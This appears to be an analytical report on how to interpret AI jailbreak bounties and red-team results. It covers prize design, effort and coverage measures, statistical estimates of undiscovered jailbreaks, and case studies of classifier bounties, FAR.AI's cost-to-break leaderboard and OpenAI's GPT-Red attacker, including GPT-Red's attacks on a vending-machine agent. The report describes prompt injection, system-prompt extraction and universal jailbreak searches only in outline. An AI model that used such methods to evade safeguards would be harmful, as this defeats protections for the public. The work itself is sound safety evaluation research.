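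The company RSA offered rewards for breaking its encryption. Schechter thought these set a reassuring minimum on the cost of breaking it. Schneier also thought RSA's challenges were good contests, but only because researchers already wanted to work on the underlying problems and the prizes drew attention to them. If Schneier is right, the size of the prize was a poor guide to how much work people had done. His explanation fits Anthropic's public demonstration and Palisade's contests better than Schechter's does, since people worked on them for far less than the market price of their time.

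Schneier's alternative was years of published analysis by people with their own reasons to look for flaws. That suits an encryption method that stays the same for decades, but developers replace AI models within months, so few people would still be using a model by the time such a record existed. A bounty is a weak substitute for that analysis, but developers have to decide whether to release a model before anything better is available.

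Schneier's own team ran a contest that is a better model. It offered $10,000 for the best criticism of Twofish, an encryption method the team had designed and fully published. Entrants could win without breaking Twofish, so the team would learn how far the best attack had got even if it fell well short.

### What software companies have paid per find

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner studied the bounty programmes for the Chrome and Firefox web browsers over three years. Chrome's programme paid out about $580,000 in 501 bounties, an average of roughly $1,160. Firefox's paid out about $570,000 in 190 bounties, an average of $3,000. Each programme therefore cost about $190,000 a year, roughly as much as one or two full-time security researchers.

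These prices don't cover the time of people who searched and found nothing, and they come from software with many flaws. The cost per find is a poor guide to how much an AI developer should spend on looking when it hopes there is nothing to find.

People find fewer bugs as a bounty programme gets older. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The number of rewarded bugs per week typically peaked soon after launch and then fell in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, the weekly number after a year is about a fifth of the first week's. The decline is slow enough that the second year would still produce about half as many bugs as the first.

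Reports to a bounty programme may fall because searchers have left rather than because flaws are running out. Maillart and colleagues found that searchers moved to newly launched programmes, where flaws were easier to find. Later finds earned higher rewards on average, but not enough to make up for the added difficulty. Each searcher also found only a limited number of flaws in any one programme, which the researchers took as support for the theory that people have different skills. A programme that receives few reports may therefore benefit more from new searchers than from more time.

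Higher pay helps, but less than one might hope. In July 2024, Google raised its largest rewards for flaws in its products by up to 200%. Wang, Banchio and colleagues report in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) that Google then received about 13 more valid bugs a month, an increase of 37%, though they could not firmly establish that the higher rewards caused the overall rise. The number of new searchers did not increase, but a few very productive ones joined, and existing participants turned to more valuable targets.

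If AI bounties work the same way, OpenAI's doubling of its biology reward probably led to much less than twice as much searching. The increase may still have been worthwhile if it attracted two or three unusually good people.

### Paying for the right thing

Because searchers respond to what the organisers pay for, the payment rule affects what a null result can show:

| Payment rule | What it encourages | What may go unsearched |
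| --- | --- | --- |
| One large prize | Ambitious attempts by people who can afford to earn nothing | Partial successes, which nobody has a reason to report |
| Partial credit | Reports of near misses, and cheap ways to gain marks | The hardest questions |
| Prizes by rank or number of successes | Many attempts on easy targets | The best-defended models and behaviours |
| Extra pay for novelty | Untried methods | Thorough checks with known methods |
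| Hourly pay or grants | Steady work, including dull work | Ideas that would occur only to someone outside the team |

In Terwiesch and Xu's model, a single prize produces the most effort on trial-and-error problems, but only if entrants don't mind risk. Few individuals can work for months for a 5% chance of being paid. Boudreau and colleagues note that in other models, several prizes work better when contestants dislike risk and differ in ability, conditions that fit most bounty hunters fairly well. Terwiesch and Xu also found that organisers can do better by tying the award to performance than by offering a fixed prize.

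Partial credit is one way to do that, but it gives participants a reason to exploit the scoring method. Those who did so in Anthropic's first bounty were responding sensibly to the rule, but Anthropic learned little about its safeguards from their efforts, which also left them less time for real attacks.

Paying for the number of successes draws people towards the weakest models. In one of Gray Swan's competitions, attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time on the weakest model and 0.5% on the strongest. If every success earned the same, an attempt on the weakest model would earn 17 times as much on average. The strongest model would get the least attention, which would partly explain its low failure rate. Organisers can correct for this by paying more for success against stronger models, or by giving each model its own prize fund.

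Rewarding novelty can lead organisers to more flaws than the ones they pay for. Rethink Priorities reports that Chrome's data included 31 awards for bugs that Google considered clever or novel. One entry in a related contest led Google to review a whole part of the browser and find several more flaws.

Someone also has to judge what counts as novel. Vague criteria are harder to exploit than precise ones, but they make searchers less sure of being paid. Rethink Priorities argues that precise criteria allow larger prizes and attract more skilled people. An organiser could use precise criteria for the main prize and set aside a smaller fund for unexpected findings.

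OpenAI's security bounty covers flaws in its software rather than jailbreaks. According to Pogorelec, it now pays extra for well-documented reports, gives larger bonuses to loyal participants and sets aside money for newly launched features. These are reasonable ways to discourage searchers from moving elsewhere.

Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) discusses stronger remedies, such as raising the price with each valid report and giving talented people grants even if they find nothing. It points out that this is close to hiring a consultant. Trail of Bits sells security reviews, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point is sound for a null result. A developer can buy 800 hours of searching at $100 an hour for $80,000. An $80,000 prize with a 10% chance of being claimed costs only $8,000 on average, but at that rate it pays for at most 80 hours.

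One advantage of a prize over hourly pay is that it attracts people the organiser would not have known to hire, because a person who already has a good idea can expect to win. Paying a core group by the hour and offering a prize to everyone else would provide some of the benefits of each.

### Complaints about current terms

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's bounties are too narrow. It criticises OpenAI's general safety bounty, for example, which mainly covers agents that cause harm. OpenAI wants a reported problem to recur at least 50% of the time, but the essay argues that a terrorist group needs a jailbreak to work only once.

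Arithmetic supports the essay's argument, since an attack that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. If searchers don't bother to report such attacks, an absence of reports doesn't rule out many that matter. OpenAI's rules allow for unreliable attacks with serious effects, but the searcher has to show that they are not a fluke. Some such test is necessary because a company can't investigate every odd output. Requiring a lower success rate for serious harms, measured over more attempts, would meet both concerns.

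The essay also criticizes the low pay. At the time of writing, OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six reports, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The essay says the most likely explanation for the small number of rewarded reports is that the systems are robust, but adds that few people may have known about the programme, or that OpenAI may have been reluctant to pay. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and rejects. But at $250 for a successful report, someone who values their time at $100 an hour could justify only two and a half hours of searching, even if they were certain to succeed. One would expect very few reports at that price, whether or not the systems are robust.

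Anthropic's programme offered up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak technique that worked on a fixed set of biological questions. As in OpenAI's biology bounty, participants had to apply or be invited, and to sign a confidentiality agreement. Google paid up to $20,000 for flaws such as leaks of private data, but nothing for getting a model to produce forbidden content. OpenAI's general bounty also excluded such content, on the grounds that it is "not addressable through traditional security fixes".

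The difficulty of repairing jailbreaks is a fair reason to exclude them from a programme meant to produce repairs, but a weak one if the aim is to gather evidence, because they are flaws whether or not anyone can easily repair them. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* proposes that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports where this is safe, and give people without a track record a way into private programmes. Publishing examples would take little effort and would give searchers some reason to trust whoever judges their reports.

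### Salaries and the employer's interest

Salaried testers are paid whether or not they find anything, so they can spend a month testing for an ability that they think the model almost certainly lacks. They can rerun failed tasks in a new harness or read hundreds of transcripts, which few people would do for a small chance of a prize. A null result from a well-run internal team can therefore reflect much more work than an unclaimed bounty.

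An internal red team's employer usually gains if the team finds nothing, and the revenue at stake in a release is far larger than any bounty. Managers decide how long the search lasts, and testers may be judging the work of colleagues they like and whose help they will need again.

Rethink Priorities sees this conflict of interest as an argument for bounties. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, told a Rethink Priorities researcher that avoiding bad incentives was one of the largest benefits of bounties compared with other ways of testing. Bounty hunters want to find something, perhaps too much, and Wang and colleagues note that most reports to Google lead to no confirmed bug. But judges can check a false report more easily than anyone can check whether a search ended too soon.

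The benefit is smaller when the developer runs the bounty. The searchers have no conflict of interest, but the developer does, and it still sets the prize, writes the rules, judges the entries and decides what to publish. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could offer a small reward for a very demanding jailbreak and then announce that nobody had claimed it.

Outside experts have a weaker version of the same problem. Rethink Priorities thinks contracting the work out could avoid most of the bad incentives. But a firm paid by the developer would like another contract, and a government institute that tests by agreement needs developers to keep giving it access. Still, both have a reason to search properly, because they have a reputation for competence to protect.

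Under Rethink Priorities' preferred design, an independent organisation or government, rather than the developer, would define dangerous abilities, judge the entries and pay up to $1 million to anyone who showed that a public model had a dangerous ability the developer's existing testers had missed. Internal teams would have a reason to be thorough, since outsiders could earn a great deal by proving them wrong. Contestants would still face the model's refusals, and Rethink Priorities worries that they might test dangerous abilities less carefully than professionals. If there were a 10% chance of a winner, the expected payout on a $1 million prize would be $100,000, enough to cover about 1,000 hours of work at $100 an hour. That is a substantial search, but a small one for a very hard ability.

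Developers could also improve their own teams' incentives by planting harmless abilities in some of the models they test and paying a bonus for each one found, since these finds would not threaten a release. The testers would have to be unable to tell these models from the ones awaiting release, or they would save their best work for the models that could earn them a bonus.

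## How to measure effort and coverage

To judge how likely a search was to succeed, outsiders need to know how much work the searchers did (effort) and how much of the relevant ground they tried (coverage). Developers report effort in at least five units, and each leaves something out:

| Unit | What it hides |
| --- | --- |
| People | How long each person worked, and how skilled they were |
| Hours | How much of the time went on repeating what others had tried |
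| Attempts | How much thought or computing went into each one |
| Money | Unpaid work, and tools that someone had already built |
| Computing time | Whether the search was looking in the right places |

The number of participants is the easiest measure of effort to misread. Fewer than half of the people Anthropic invited to its first jailbreak bounty became active, and the company had to judge their skill mostly from written applications. Sharma and colleagues report that a Claude model scored the applications from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and that the highest scorers were admitted.

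An attempt can be a sentence someone typed in ten seconds or the result of a long automated search. *Risk Under Pressure* points out that the computing power used by different attacks can vary by orders of magnitude, and proposes measuring attacks by that instead of reporting a success rate for a fixed number of attempts.

Reporting results for only one budget causes a similar problem. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) observes that tests of AI security agents commonly measure peak ability under generous computing budgets. Such budgets are suitable for testing a claim that a model cannot do something, but a success on a large budget doesn't show that a petty criminal could afford the attack.

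Even a huge amount of computing time can leave obvious gaps in coverage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 chips, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Yet AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. AISI could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, which real attackers can't, and OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. But AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones, so the GPU hours were a poor guide to how many jailbreaks remained.

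### Turning usage logs into hours

Anthropic's estimate of 4,720 hours for its first bounty is one of the few with a published method. Nobody timed the participants, but the company had a record of every query they sent.

Sharma and colleagues divided time into buckets of equal length and treated a participant as working throughout any bucket in which they sent a query. Suppose the buckets last 30 minutes and someone sends queries at 10:02, 10:10, 10:50 and 14:05. The first two fall in the same bucket, so the person has three active buckets and an estimated working time of an hour and a half.

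The estimate of hours worked depends on the length of the time buckets. Short buckets leave out time people spend thinking between queries, while long ones include breaks such as lunch. To choose a length, the researchers paid participants $50 each to report how long they had worked, and told them that the payment did not depend on the answer. They used the length that brought the total from the logs closest to the total reported by 69 respondents, and applied it to everyone in the programme.

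To see how much the estimate depended on who had answered, they used the bootstrap, a standard resampling method. They drew 69 responses at random, with replacement, from the 69 they had, so some people appeared more than once and others not at all. They then recalculated the bucket length and the total hours, and repeated the whole process 100,000 times.

An ordinary 90% interval would run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those totals. Sharma and colleagues tested this interval by splitting the respondents 1,000 times into 45 for fitting the method and 24 for testing it. To contain the test group's reported hours 90% of the time, the interval had to run from about the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile, so the ordinary one would have been much too narrow. The corrected interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and the paper's headline claim of "over 3,000" hours sensibly uses its lower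 end.

The method treats the survey answers as true, so the interval does not account for respondents generally overstating their hours. Sharma and colleagues warn that the estimate may therefore be too high. If respondents overstated by 25%, the best estimate would fall to roughly 3,800 hours, and the interval to about 2,600 to 5,900. People who answered the survey may also have worked differently from those who didn't.

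Still, uncertainty about the hours matters less than uncertainty about how hard the jailbreak is to find. Under the wide spread of beliefs used earlier, a search would miss an existing jailbreak 49% of the time if the hours were at the bottom of Anthropic's interval and 34% of the time if they were at the top.

### When software does the searching

Some of the queries in Anthropic's bounty may have come from programs. When Sharma and colleagues left out queries that arrived more than 1.5 times as fast as the highest manual rate, their estimate changed by less than 150 hours. Automated attempts could still have been common. If a participant typed one query and a script sent 1,000 more in the same half hour, removing the script's queries would not change the estimate.

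The method would work much worse for a bounty held now, because participants can use AI agents. An agent that searches all night would be counted as active in every time bucket, even though its owner is asleep. It may also make more attempts in an hour than a person makes in a month, and that work would still be logged as one hour.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models, using as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of that type. GPT-Red attacked a set of defending models while they trained to resist it, so it had to keep finding stronger attacks. OpenAI then compared it with human red-teamers in a copy of Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

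OpenAI does not give the number of hours or attempts behind either figure, so nobody can work out how many hours of human red-teaming GPT-Red is equivalent to. That number would also depend on the model being attacked. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Another million attempts by GPT-Red would provide little evidence about how GPT-5.6 Sol would respond to an attacker it hadn't been trained against.

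The target's logs can leave out most of an automated search. When OpenAI set GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office, GPT-Red first improved its attacks on a simulated copy. It then used the improved attacks on the real machine, where it changed prices and cancelled another customer's order. A count of attempts from the real machine's logs would have left out every attempt on the copy.

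Searches run by an AI agent still take human effort. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), an agent tried to extract secrets from other models' hidden instructions, and a human researcher steered it after the automated search stalled. A useful report would give the computing cost, the number of attempts and the hours people spent steering, since none of these can substitute for the others.

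### FAR.AI's cost to break a model

In July 2026, FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that measures safeguards by what an attacker would have to spend to get past them (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

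Each combination went through up to three rounds for each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. It first had to work on at least half of eight forbidden requests, and then on at least half of another 24. In the last round, it counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the subject. The early rounds saved money by dropping weak combinations before the final test.

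| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per random find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's combinations worked far more often than the random ones. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations and 6% of the random ones were universal jailbreaks in at least one subject. Reporting only "1,500 attempts" would have hidden this difference.

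The dollar figures cover only the fees for running the models, not the expert's time or the work of building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without the toolkit, the figures are useful for comparing models but not as an absolute price.

They also calculated a stricter figure for an attacker who wants a single jailbreak and tests it on about 100 requests to confirm that it is reliable. This figure counts near-duplicates as less than a full find, because ten versions of one trick reveal only one weakness. The cost was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where neither model was jailbroken. The models stayed in the same order, but the order of the subjects changed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, names cyber as Grok's weakest subject, at $24 per find, but on the stricter measure cyber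 was the most expensive of the four subjects in which Grok was jailbroken.

The announcement also says that $58 bought an attack that worked on Grok in every subject. That overstates the result. The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one subject, and the tests found none that worked on Grok in biology.

The cost figure for the two models in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak comes from the rule of three. If 1,000 random combinations contain no universal jailbreak, the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, so an attacker should expect to test at least about 330 combinations. Timm and colleagues estimate that this would cost at least $14,200. They give the same minimum for Grok in biology as for Claude Fable 5, so it reflects how long FAR.AI searched and can't show which model is harder to break.

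It also applies only to this search method. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which they say can be especially effective against the strongest models. AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in a few hours, though with much better access.

Another problem is that the automated grader missed 24% of the jailbroken answers that people had confirmed, including 20 of 60 in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% standard. The misses may fall mainly on weaker answers, and the expert's combinations did produce ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, so the standard could be met. But the null results in biology are weaker evidence than those in cyber, where the grader missed 11%. Timm and colleagues acknowledge the missed jailbreaks but don't think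 they affect the comparison between models.

### What a search has to cover

Coverage is the share of relevant tasks, methods and conditions that a search tried. For AI models, it has at least four parts.

The first is tasks. FAR.AI's more technical set of requests covered six topics in each of its five subjects. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage by how many of six threat categories a search activates, and reports discovery rate and novelty separately. That coverage score is useful for comparing attackers, but it counts only successful attacks, so it would be zero for every null result.

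Coverage of methods depends on how finely one divides them. FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations were at most 0.0015% of those possible, but they included all 23 main strategies in its toolkit. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) measures how much of a system's operating conditions its data leave uncovered, and can require a minimum number of observations before counting a condition as covered. Jailbreak testers could adopt the same rule, since one clumsy attempt at a method is very weak evidence of whether it works.

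The third part is languages and tools. In the study of leaked secrets, 170 of the 300 successes involved a language other than English. An English-only search might still have succeeded in some of those cases, because the study recorded only the first success against each model. French appears most often among the languages because the agent tried it first, and models left the test once they had leaked their secret. FAR.AI tested only chats, so its results don't cover models that can run programs or browse the web.

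The last part is the attacker's skill. A beginner and an expert may get very different results from the same method in the same language, as FAR.AI's random and expert combinations did.

A large crowd can try only a small share of the possible attacks. Suppose there are 10 forbidden tasks, 20 methods and 5 languages, which makes 1,000 combinations. If 2,000 contestants make 50 attempts each, but all of them write in English and use the same four popular methods they found online, their 100,000 attempts cover 40 combinations, or 4%. Another 2,000 contestants like them would add almost no coverage. A team of five could try every combination ten times with 10,000 attempts. The crowd may still be more likely to succeed, since methods are often popular because they work.

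AI searchers can also miss the same flaws as each other. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), eight AI agents searched code for security flaws that researchers already knew about. The best four each found about three-quarters of the flaws. If their misses were independent, any three of those four would together find more than 98%, but the best three together found only about 90%. All eight together found only one more flaw than the best four, and every agent missed the same 23.

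### Estimating the chance of something new

If a search finds many jailbreaks, the pattern of finds can show how much the search has missed. One way to estimate this is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while working on the German Enigma code and I. J. Good published in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple argument for it, but Good later forgot the details.

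Suppose a jailbreak bounty receives 200 successful reports, and 30 of them use a technique that appears in no other report. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of these reports divided by the total, or 30/200, so about 15% of the next reports should use a technique that nobody has reported yet.

This is reasonable because 30 of the 200 reports, or 15%, used a technique that appears in none of the other 199. The next report should have about the same chance of using a new technique.

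The estimate is the chance that the next report will describe a new technique, not the number of techniques still undiscovered. That 15% could come from five fairly common techniques or 500 rare ones. The estimate also depends on how the organisers sort the reports. If they group the 200 reports into ten broad families, every family may contain at least two reports, in which case the estimate falls to zero even though the evidence is the same.

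Marcel Böhme brought the Good-Turing estimate into software testing with *STADS* (2018), which treats testing as a search for new species. Böhme was mainly interested in fuzzing, in which one program feeds another large numbers of generated inputs and watches for unusual behaviour. The estimate gives the chance that the next input will reveal a new kind of behaviour. Its mean squared error is below 1/n for n inputs, so with 200 independent reports the typical error would be at most about seven percentage points.

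*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) also applies the idea to what language models know. It counts how often a model mentions each mathematical theorem over many queries, and uses the rare ones to estimate how many more would appear if the same kind of queries continued. This comes close to measuring a hidden ability, but it can't detect a theorem that the model would mention only in response to a better prompt.

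Contestants who copy one another also distort the estimate. Suppose other contestants copy 20 of the 30 one-off techniques and submit one more report of each. There are now 220 reports and only 10 one-off techniques, so the estimate drops from 15% to under 5%. That may be accurate for the next report from the same crowd, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who doesn't read the crowd's forums.

If nobody succeeds, there are no reports to sort, and the estimate is zero divided by zero. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a partial solution. A fuzzer that has found no errors has still triggered many kinds of ordinary behaviour, and an error would be a new kind. The chance of triggering any new kind is therefore an upper bound on the chance of triggering an error.

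A developer could do the same with failed jailbreaks by sorting the model's replies into kinds, such as flat refusals, vague answers and partly useful ones. If 20 of 10,000 failed attempts each produced a kind of reply that appeared only once, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is at most about 0.2%. The rule of three gives a tighter bound of 0.03% from the same attempts, so the sorting is more useful as a warning. If new kinds of reply keep appearing, the search has not yet covered everything the model might do.

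### Estimating the total from two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, works on the findings of two teams.

Suppose the first team finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If its 30 flaws are also 30% of all the flaws, the total is 100. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the overlap, here 40 × 30 / 12. The teams have found 58 different flaws between them, which leaves about 42 still to be found.

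*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a proposal to use this in software security. One team reviews the code and leaves the flaws it finds unfixed, and a second team then looks for them. The survey warns that the estimate may be of little use if programmers change the code quickly, because each change can add new flaws. Developers of AI models face the same difficulty when they update safeguards during a test.

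The formula assumes that the teams work independently. If the second team had read the first team's notes and the overlap had been 24, the estimated total would be 50, and only 4 flaws would seem to remain instead of 42. If the teams agree to work on different areas, the estimate will be too high because their findings will overlap less.

Even if the teams work independently, the formula will underestimate the total when some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, and each team has a 60% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each team finds about 35 flaws, and the overlap of 18 or 19 consists almost entirely of easy ones. The formula then gives a total of about 66 instead of 100.

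Overlap between two searchers' findings can be seriously misleading when both are AI agents. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that AI coding agents report with those that human maintainers fix. For the typical type of bug, separate runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the human list. Other models also tended to find the same bugs as GPT-5.6 Luna. An estimate of the remaining flaws based on overlap would therefore be too low with two AI agents, and could be too high with an agent and a human team.

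Researchers have begun to use the method on AI systems. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses it to estimate how many of an agent's actions are missing from the logs, and tests it on synthetic data. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for jailbreaks. Developers would first have to agree on what counts as one find and how to weigh a minor jailbreak against a severe one. Anthropic notes that there is no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system.

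Capture-recapture also fails when both teams find nothing, because the formula divides zero by zero. Chapman's version, a common correction, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. This avoids dividing by zero, but it estimates zero flaws no matter how briefly the teams searched. The teams could instead compare near misses, such as single forbidden questions that a model answered, but estimating how many near misses remain would not show whether a universal jailbreak exists.

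## Systems that faced both a bounty and an expert team

If nobody wins a bounty, an expert team can attack the same system to show whether the participants missed something. Developers rarely publish both results, and the clearest example is in a footnote.

### Four versions of Anthropic's classifiers

In January 2026, Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei and colleagues published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a follow-up to the first classifier study by Sharma and colleagues. They ran bounties on four systems. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic marked the answers by the half-detail standard of its first bounty. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if more than five of its eight answers passed. The top payout was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round.

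The last-generation system had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The exchange system used a single classifier that read each reply together with its prompt. To save money, the two-stage system used a small classifier to screen all traffic and pass about a tenth of it to a stronger one. The production system replaced the small classifier with a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

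| System | Model it guarded | Attempts | High-risk finds | Finds per million attempts | Discovery time | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones | 4 |
| Exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 100 hours for the universal one | 1 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 33 hours on average | 0 |
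| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 30 hours | 0 |

All four refused less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic. Unlike the prototype in Anthropic's first bounty, these were systems that a company could sell.

The rate of finds falls with each row of the table, but much of that could be luck. If the last-generation and production systems were equally easy to break, the production system would still do this well about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 finds in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000, and a difference that large would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the newer designs are harder to break, but there is hardly any evidence that the production system is better than the two-stage one.

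Partway through, Anthropic also changed the rules for the two-stage and production systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old ones and their marking schemes to practise on, and shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks. These changes should have helped participants, so the low rates are a little more impressive, unless the new questions were harder.

Participants reported their own discovery times, and these are a poor basis for comparing the systems. The production system had the longest minimum discovery time, as Sharma and colleagues note, but it had only one find, and the fastest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than the fastest of one.

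The footnote is about the two-stage system. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for it, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did. According to Sharma and colleagues, finding it took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Why a bound of five in a million did not help

Other people found universal jailbreaks, even though 569,000 attempts produced none. By the rule of three, those attempts put a 95% upper bound of 3/569,000 on the success rate, or only about 5 in a million per attempt.

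One reason is that each attempt is a single query, and software can send many. At a success rate of 5 in a million, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts for one expected success. Participants in the production system's bounty averaged about 114 attempts an hour, so at their pace this would take nearly 1,700 hours. A program sending three queries a second would need less than 18 hours. So even if the bound had applied to the experts' automated tools, it would not have ruled out success.

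Attempts also build on one another. The high-risk vulnerabilities took 33 hours each on average, so many of the 569,000 attempts were probably steps in a much smaller number of long efforts. If there were 300 separate efforts, the upper bound would be about 1% per effort, which is much less reassuring.

More importantly, the bound covers only attempts like those in the bounty. If one attempt in 1,000 resembled what the experts did, only 569 attempts would be relevant, and the upper bound for the experts' kind of search would be about 0.5% per attempt, a thousand times higher than the bound for all attempts. If nobody in the bounty worked the way the experts did, the bounty provides no evidence about the experts' chances.

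The experts had more skill and better tools, and they may have spent more time. Access is less likely to explain the better tools, because bounty participants could also reach the model through an API (a connection for software) and so could have automated their attacks. But building the tools would have been a lot of work for a prize they might not win. The footnote omits how many experts there were, how long they worked and what access they had, so outsiders can't tell how much each advantage contributed. It also omits whether the experts faced the same questions and marking scheme.

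The experts' success should make readers more cautious about the null result for the production system. Anthropic's summary of the study says that no red-teamer has yet found a universal jailbreak for that system, after more than 1,700 hours of work. It does not mention that experts broke the two-stage system after a bounty had failed to, even though the bounty involved almost three times as many attempts. According to the study's acknowledgements, AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI tested "various versions" of the system, but the study does not specify which versions or what they found.

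Past experience also suggests starting with a high probability that experts could break the production system. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI had jailbroken every frontier system it tested. One bounty's null result lowers such a high starting probability only a little.

A universal jailbreak may not give an attacker everything the model knows, because getting past the classifiers can make the model's answers worse. Sharma and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 49% under one attack that could evade the previous-generation classifiers and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score 25%. The difference between the attacks is a concern because it suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the answers.

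### Eight searches of Fable 5's cyber safeguards

Anthropic published a wider set of results in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers meant to block hacking. It wrote in the system card that it expected these safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it did not expect them to be perfect.

Most of the testers worked on a set of realistic offensive tasks, such as exploiting known software flaws, creating ransomware or taking over a target machine. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed at one, the likely cause was the safeguards and not a lack of ability.

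| Searcher | Target | Effort | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Harmful answers to single requests within hours, then some steps of longer tasks, but no reliable completion of long ones |
| Public bounty, run with Gray Swan | Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two of the simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
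| Private bounty, run with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of the short tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one jailbreak, and about five more looking for a universal one | A working exploit for the Firefox browser and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
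| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No figure published | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

AISI and the unnamed partner are the most directly comparable, since both tested the launch safeguards with single requests. None of the 30 public jailbreaks the partner tried got a harmful answer, but within a few hours AISI had developed one that did. The partner's result is good evidence that someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum would fail, but very little evidence about people who can invent their own. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that in FAR.AI's July tests, Fable 5 held up against attacks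 that the team had assembled mostly from published methods. This fits the same pattern, although Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards by then.

Trajectory Labs can also be compared with the public bounty participants, because both attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's. Around 1,000 hours of public effort produced jailbreaks for two simple tasks. Trajectory Labs completed several simple tasks and one much more serious one, the Firefox exploit. It had advantages that the public lacked. Its jailbreak used a custom harness and repeated attempts, whereas bounty participants worked inside Gray Swan's platform without API access, could not automate much, and could not return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Trajectory Labs had also developed its method on an earlier version of the safeguards, so the five days it spent adapting the jailbreak do not include the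 time spent inventing the method.

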